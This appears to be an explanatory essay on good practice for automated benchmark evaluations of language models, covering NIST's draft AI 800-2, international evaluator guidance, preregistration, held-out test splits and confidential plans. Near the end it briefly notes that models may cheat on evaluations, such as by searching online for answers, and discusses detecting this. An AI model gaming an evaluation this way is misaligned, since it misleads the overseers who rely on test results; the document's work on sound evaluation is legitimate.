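In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments until 31 March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. It is unclear whether NIST has published a final version.

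NIST wants evaluators to define their objectives first and then select benchmarks that meet them. A team concerned about misuse would therefore need to describe that misuse in its objective to have a basis for choosing between benchmarks. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, but not red teaming by people or evaluations that depend on human participants, such as the biology trial. NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation.

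A broader NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, is for designing tests of many kinds of AI system around their real-world risks, according to UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*. It follows the same order, with an organisation setting out its objectives before it decides what to measure, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It wrote the document for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. The document draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2 and still cites the January draft, although it cites other sources from as late as May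 2026.

Before running an evaluation, the International Network tells evaluators to state its purpose, define the capability they want to measure, and give reasons for thinking that the benchmark measures it. The definition should say what it leaves out and whether the capability has parts that need separate scores. These steps address much the same gaps that Bean and colleagues found in published benchmarks.

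When a benchmark is related to the evaluator's question but does not measure the answer directly, the Network recommends using threat models, use cases and expert knowledge to support the connection. Suppose an evaluator wants to use written virology questions to judge whether a model helps beginners make a virus. Under the biology trial's threat model, the evaluator would need evidence that good written answers help an untrained person in the lab. The trial suggests that such answers may help much less than the test scores imply.

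The Network's document excludes more than it covers. Building new evaluations and interpreting results are both out of scope. So are six kinds of test:

- attacks on a model's safeguards;
- tests of agents that use tools over many steps;
- assessments that need specialist judges;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- trials of how much AI helps people;
- open-world evaluations.

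SWE-bench as companies now use it, METR's time horizon and the biology trial would all fall outside the scope of the Network's guidance. But the Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other guidance for the rest.

Preregistration appears only in the Network's glossary, which calls it best practice and defines it as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluator gets set up with the model. Drafting the report early is useful because an evaluator who can't work out where a number would go in the report probably doesn't need it. But the definition does not include depositing the plan with anyone else, so an evaluator could meet it entirely in-house, and outsiders would have to trust that the plan had not changed.

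### The EU's Code and the UK's institute

Carro and colleagues report that companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the systemic risks in question and draw on independent sources of information when they design them. The International Network adds that the evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can obtain the same result).

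Neither account mentions a requirement to preregister. A dated plan would still help a company demonstrate internal validity, because outsiders could see that the company chose the test before seeing the score.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, uses preregistration. According to Carro and colleagues, the institute wrote in 2024 that preregistration speeds up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. This is a different reason to preregister from preventing p-hacking. Evaluators who have already agreed on the experiments can start them as soon as a model arrives, instead of using limited access time to debate the design. Carro and colleagues say that the institute, like others who recommend preregistration, gives few details of how to do it.

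### Searching for a model's best performance

A fixed plan seems to conflict with capability elicitation, one of an evaluator's main jobs. Evaluators change prompts, tools and settings after seeing a model's answers to find out what it can really do. A model may fail a test because it misread the instructions, refused a harmless question or lacked a calculator, so without elicitation an evaluator could declare a dangerous model harmless. But trying many settings and reporting the best score is much the same as p-hacking.

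A plan for testing attacks on image classifiers could leave the search for attacks open, because one working attack is enough to prove the weakness. A high benchmark score is weaker evidence, since the best of twenty prompts may have scored highest by luck. The evaluator therefore needs to test the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used in the search.

The International Network recommends dividing the test questions into three sets with no overlap. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on the first set, typically two to five questions. The tuning set, with 70% to 80% of the questions, is for comparing prompts and settings. The remaining 20% to 30% are for the final run, and the evaluator does not look at them until tuning is over. The evaluator records each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

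In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 500 chemistry questions and uses 5 to explore, 370 to tune and 125 for the final run. The plan fixes this split, the scoring and the metric. The evaluator can change the prompt, the tools and the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), but can try at most 20 configurations. The final run uses the configuration with the highest tuning score. The log might look like this:

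| Configuration | Change | Reason | Score on the tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; plain question, default settings | Starting point | 41% |
| 2 | Explained that the questions come from an exam | The model had refused some of them | 48% |
| 3 | Raised the reasoning effort | Mistakes in long calculations | 57% |
| 4 | Added a calculator | Remaining arithmetic errors | 63% |
| 5 | Added five solved examples | Answers in the wrong format | 62% |

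The evaluator stops here, freezes configuration 4 and runs it once on the 125 unseen questions. It gets 75 right, so the result to report is 60%. The 63% is probably slightly too high, because the evaluator chose configuration 4 for doing well on the questions that produced that score. If the evaluator also wants to report how much the tuning helped, it should run configuration 1 on the unseen questions.

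The plan now has a rule for every decision that would otherwise have been left open, and the evaluator can still respond to what the model did. The plan should also cover accidents. For example, it might allow a question to be rerun only if the connection failed, which the evaluator can check without seeing the score. If someone thinks of a better prompt after the final run, any result from that prompt is exploratory until the evaluator has tried it on new questions.

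This method makes the final estimate less precise. With 125 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 51% to 69%. If the evaluator had tuned on 120 questions and kept 375 for the final test, the interval would have been 55% to 65%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. A smaller tuning set would often be enough to compare only a few configurations. Related questions, such as three about the same reaction, should go into the same set so that the evaluator doesn't tune on near-copies of the final test questions.

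A held-out set does not protect against contamination, since the model may have seen all 500 questions in training. The final score shows what one evaluator achieved with at most 20 configurations, and a determined user could find a better configuration. A company that relies on the score to decide whether a model is safe should therefore allow for the model being more capable than the score suggests.

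### Choices that the threat model should settle

The number of attempts can change a score more than any prompt. Some evaluators report pass@*k*, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a question on each independent attempt has a

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

chance of solving it at least once in ten. An attacker who can tell a working answer from a bad one, as when a piece of code either breaks into a computer or doesn't, gets the benefit of all ten attempts. A beginner who can't tell which of ten laboratory recipes is right is closer to the 30%. The threat model should determine *k* in advance.

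The Network also asks evaluators to explain how their objective justifies testing the model with its safeguards on or off, and to describe any attempt to get around the safeguards. Testing with safeguards off shows what someone who had defeated them could do, while testing with them on shows something closer to what an ordinary user would get.

An evaluator comparing several models must score them all the same way. The Network is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. But an evaluator who tries 20 prompts on one company's model and two on a competitor's favours the first, even if both final runs use unseen questions. The plan could give each model the same number of configurations or the same budget. The same applies to the harness, as ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra showed.

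The Network also warns that models may cheat, for example by searching for the answers online. It suggests cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using another model to scan the records for cheating. It doesn't say how to score an attempt in which the model cheated, though METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that evaluators need to decide this before the run.

### Confidential plans

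Publishing some plans would do harm. A detailed threat model for a biological attack might help an attacker. A list of test questions could end up in training data, and a developer who knew exactly what an evaluator would test could prepare the model for it.

Carro and colleagues therefore allow private preregistration. A team can share its plan with a secure third party or a review board and leave sensitive details out of any public version. For most evaluations, the team could publish the purpose, the metric, the number of questions, the limits on tuning and the exclusion rules, and keep only the questions and any dangerous details secret. Readers could then check nearly everything that affects the statistics.

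Carro and colleagues leave the question of who should hold the secret part for later work. The developer is a poor choice because it could adapt the model. AsPredicted keeps a plan private until the researchers release it, so a team could leave an embarrassing plan hidden. The Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo, which prevents this but would also expose any dangerous details.

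A team could also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later gets the file can recompute the code and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. This is free and doesn't require trusting a third party to hold the plan. But a team could publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the plan that fits its results.

A holder who counts the plans and announces the total would prevent this. National AI institutes are plausible candidates, since governments already trust some of them with sensitive tests. NIST is gaining experience with similar secret material. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary programme in which the agency tests submitted models on blind data. An institute that runs evaluations would need someone else to hold its own plans.

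Secrecy is not always necessary. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial even though it covered a subject as sensitive as novices making viruses, and Thomas and colleagues filed their plan before the first eligible model was released. But both groups were writing research papers. A company testing its own product has more to lose from a public plan, because outsiders would notice if a planned test was missing from the results.

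### What planning costs a small team

Carro and colleagues' user guide has 24 task lists for before preregistration and 14 for after it. In the face recognition example, the three evaluators spend a week writing the plan, and one of them spends two more weeks collecting comments. If they work full-time in the weeks the timetable assigns to them, this takes 5 of 48 person-weeks, or about a tenth of the project. It also delays data collection until the fourth week. The extra time is worthwhile if reviewers catch the problem with ten faces per group, which the evaluators would otherwise discover after seven weeks of collecting data.

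The share would be much higher for a two-person team that has a few days with a model before its release. Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for evaluations with very short deadlines, purely exploratory work, and routine tests with established methods. Exempting evaluations with short deadlines is awkward because a rushed team is especially likely to improvise its analysis. A team that repeats the same kind of test could write one standing plan when it is less busy and record only what differs for each new model.

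The International Network says it doesn't know which of its practices an evaluator with little money should put first. The cases so far suggest starting with the decisions that can reverse a result and take minutes to write down, before writing a glossary or a list of stakeholders. These decisions are the primary metric, the exclusion rules, how to treat cheating, and which questions to reserve for the final run.
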